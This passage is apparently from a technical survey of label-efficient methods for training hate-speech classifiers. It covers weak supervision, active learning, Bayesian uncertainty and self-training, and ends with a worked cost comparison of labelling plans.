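Zhu and colleagues then reduced the number of human labels. With fewer than five per class, one of the best weakly supervised methods outperformed fine-tuning. With ten per class, or 20 labels for a two-class task, fine-tuning outperformed that method on three of the four text classification datasets. Fine-tuning ran for a fixed 6,000 steps with preset settings, so it needed no validation labels.

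Combining the rules' labels with human labels helped a little, but with 50 human labels per class, it improved on human labels alone by less than 1 per cent on six of the eight datasets. The simplest method, training on the rules' labels and then on the human ones, did about as well as the elaborate methods. Human labels helped most when many of them contradicted the rules, so a team that checks pseudo-labels by hand will probably learn most from the ones that turn out to be wrong.

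Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that those datasets were too easy. They measured how many human labels ordinary fine-tuning needs to match a model that also trained on labels produced by the rules. Fine-tuning needed fewer than 200 on four of six older datasets, but more than 1,000 on two new ones with 31 and 77 classes.

The new dataset most similar to hate-speech data consists of sentences from terms of service, sorted into nine classes. More than 90 per cent of the sentences belong to one class. With 200 human labels, macro-F1 was 0.347 without the rules and 0.582 with them. A random 200 would include fewer than 20 sentences from the other eight classes combined, so rules that find more of them are valuable. But a law graduate student wrote those rules, and expert time costs money too. Better rules can replace more labels. On a chemistry dataset, raising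 the rules' precision from 0.55 to 0.63 doubled the number of labels they could replace, from about 800 to 1,600.

### Choosing which posts people label

Active learning tries to get more out of each label by selecting the posts that people see:

1. People label a small starting set, and the team trains a classifier on it.
2. The classifier scores the pool.
3. A selection rule picks a batch. The least-confidence rule, for instance, picks the posts with scores closest to 0.5.
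4. People label the batch, and the team retrains the classifier on all the labels so far and returns to step 2.

Suppose the classifier gives "make me a sandwich, woman" a 0.97 probability of being misogynous and "the kitchen awaits you" 0.52. Pseudo-labelling would add the first post to the training set and leave out the second, while active learning would send the second to a person to label.

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this on two labelled collections, the Founta tweets and Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks. They built pools of 20,000 posts from each collection, with 50, 10 or 5 per cent abuse. They started with 20 posts chosen partly by keyword and added 50 at a time, up to 2,000. The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over three runs.

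| Pool | All 20,000 labels | Best score with up to 2,000 chosen labels | Labels needed for 90 per cent of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50 per cent abuse | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 10 per cent | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 5 per cent | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
| Tweets, 50 per cent abuse | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets, 10 per cent | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets, 5 per cent | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

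Much of this efficiency comes from pretraining, since DistilRoBERTa also learned quickly from randomly chosen posts. On the Wikipedia pools with 5 and 10 per cent abuse, active learning reached the 90 per cent mark with 100 to 150 fewer labels than random selection, and its best score was 2 to 4 points higher.

Active learning helped most where abuse was rare because it kept choosing abusive posts. A random sample of 220 posts from a pool with 5 per cent abuse would contain about 11 abusive ones, while the least-confidence rule moved the labelled set towards an even split. That more even split probably also explains how training on 2,000 chosen labels could beat training on all 20,000. The comparison slightly favours active learning, since Kirk and colleagues report the highest test score reached at any point in the run.

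They also warn that both collections contain mostly explicit abuse, which may be easier to learn from a few examples. Posts that confuse a classifier may take people longer to judge or be more distressing to read, so labelling 200 of them could cost more than labelling 200 random posts.

A newer test by Hakimi and colleagues found much less benefit. They tried four selection rules, each adding 500 comments to a starting set of 30. With human labels, the best rule scored 0.2 to 2.6 points above random selection, depending on the model. With GPT-5.2's labels, the difference ranged from −2.6 to +1.9. They conclude that no rule reliably beats random selection in their pool. A language model had already filtered that pool for comments about immigration, and about 22 per cent of them were hostile, so a random sample already contained many hostile comments. This fits with Kirk and colleagues' finding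 that the benefit grows as abuse gets rarer. Neither study tested a pool where 0.29 per cent of posts are hateful.

### Combining human labels with pseudo-labels

Active learning uses the uncertain posts and pseudo-labelling uses the confident ones, so a team can do both in the same loop. In *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning*, Schröder and Heyer (2024) reproduced four earlier self-training methods and developed a new one for combining the two, HAST, which they tested on four text datasets.

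*Bayesian Methods for Semi-supervised Text Annotation* (Miok, Pirš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2020) addresses the related problem of finding hate-speech labels that people should check again. It relies on dropout, which randomly switches off 10 per cent of BERT's units at each training step. Miok and colleagues left dropout on after training and ran every post through the model many times. The average of the predictions gives the class, and their variance measures the uncertainty of the prediction. This approximates Bayesian inference, which uses many plausible models instead of one.

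The variance predicted errors well. On 1,000 Slovene Facebook comments, accuracy was 71 per cent overall and 83 per cent on the 500 with the lowest variance, so the higher-variance half contained about 205 of the 290 errors. For English tweets, the higher-variance half contained about 88 of the 90 errors. A moderator who rechecked only that half would see most of the mistakes but would miss those the model made confidently.

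Miok and colleagues then deleted the posts with the most uncertain predictions from the training data, between 15 and 35 per cent of each set. Accuracy rose from 72 to 74 per cent in Croatian and from 71 to 72 in Slovene, but fell from 91 to 87 in English. They suggest that the English labels were cleaner. If so, the deleted English posts were hard to classify but correctly labelled, the kind of example that active learning pays people to label.

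A Bayesian ensemble that combines BERT with two older classifiers, and learns each one's typical errors, raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.02. Its probabilities are meant to be shown to annotators as a hint, but no annotators tried it. All the experiments started from fully labelled data, so they measure the quality of the checks, not how many labels a team would save.

### A worked example with invented prices

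Suppose a team is choosing between 400 training labels with a pool of unlabelled data and 1,200 training labels alone. A label costs 50 cents, an hour of computing $2 and an hour of staff time $50. The semi-supervised method needs a larger validation set, because the team has to choose a confidence threshold and check whether the pseudo-labels are making the classifier worse. The method also takes ten hours to set up.

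| | 400 labels plus pool | 1,200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | $200 | $600 |
| Validation labels | $200 (400 posts) | $100 (200 posts) |
| Computing | $80 (40 hours) | $8 (4 hours) |
| Extra staff time | $500 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$980** | **$708** |

The pool is $228 cheaper if the team ignores staff time and $272 dearer if it doesn't. Both figures assume that the two plans produce equally good classifiers, so that the pool replaces 800 labels. More generally, using the pool saves

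p × (K − V) − C

where p is the price of a label, K is the number of training labels the pool replaces, V is the number of extra validation labels (200 here) and C is the extra cost of computing and staff ($572). The pool pays for itself when K exceeds V + C/p:

| Price of a label | Labels the pool must replace | The same, if set-up takes no staff time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | 7,350 | 1,100 |
| $0.50 | 1,344 | 344 |
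| $6.40 | 289 | 211 |

Hakimi and colleagues paid about eight cents per comment. A meme label would cost about $6.40 if three annotators each spent 8.5 minutes on it at $15 an hour.

Most estimates of K from real experiments are below these thresholds. With about 400 labels, SemiMemes saved roughly 290 labels on MAMI and 50 on Hateful Memes. At $6.40 a label, a K of 290 just breaks even, while a K of 50 loses about $1,500 and a K of 800 saves about $3,300. When labels are expensive, the result depends mainly on K, which the team knows least about. When labels are cheap, staff time matters more, so a team that already has working code from another project could reach a different answer.

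Machine labels can greatly increase K. For three of the four classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained, $28 of GPT-5.2 labels replaced more than 3,800 human ones. The guidelines took about the same work for human and machine labels, because the team reused them as GPT-5.2's prompt.

Both plans can fail when hateful posts are rare. If 0.29 per cent of posts are hateful, 400 randomly chosen posts include about one hateful post, and 1,200 include three or four. The example only makes sense if the team first raises the share of hateful posts in its sample, for instance by active learning.

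The team can estimate K after it has bought the 400 labels. It trains the supervised-only model on 100, 200 and all 400 labels, using several random subsets for the smaller sizes, then repeats the 100-label and 200-label runs with the pool added. If the model trained on 200 labels plus the pool scores as well as the one trained on 400 labels alone, K is about 200 at 200 labels. K may be larger or smaller at 400 labels, since the savings in published experiments change with the label count.
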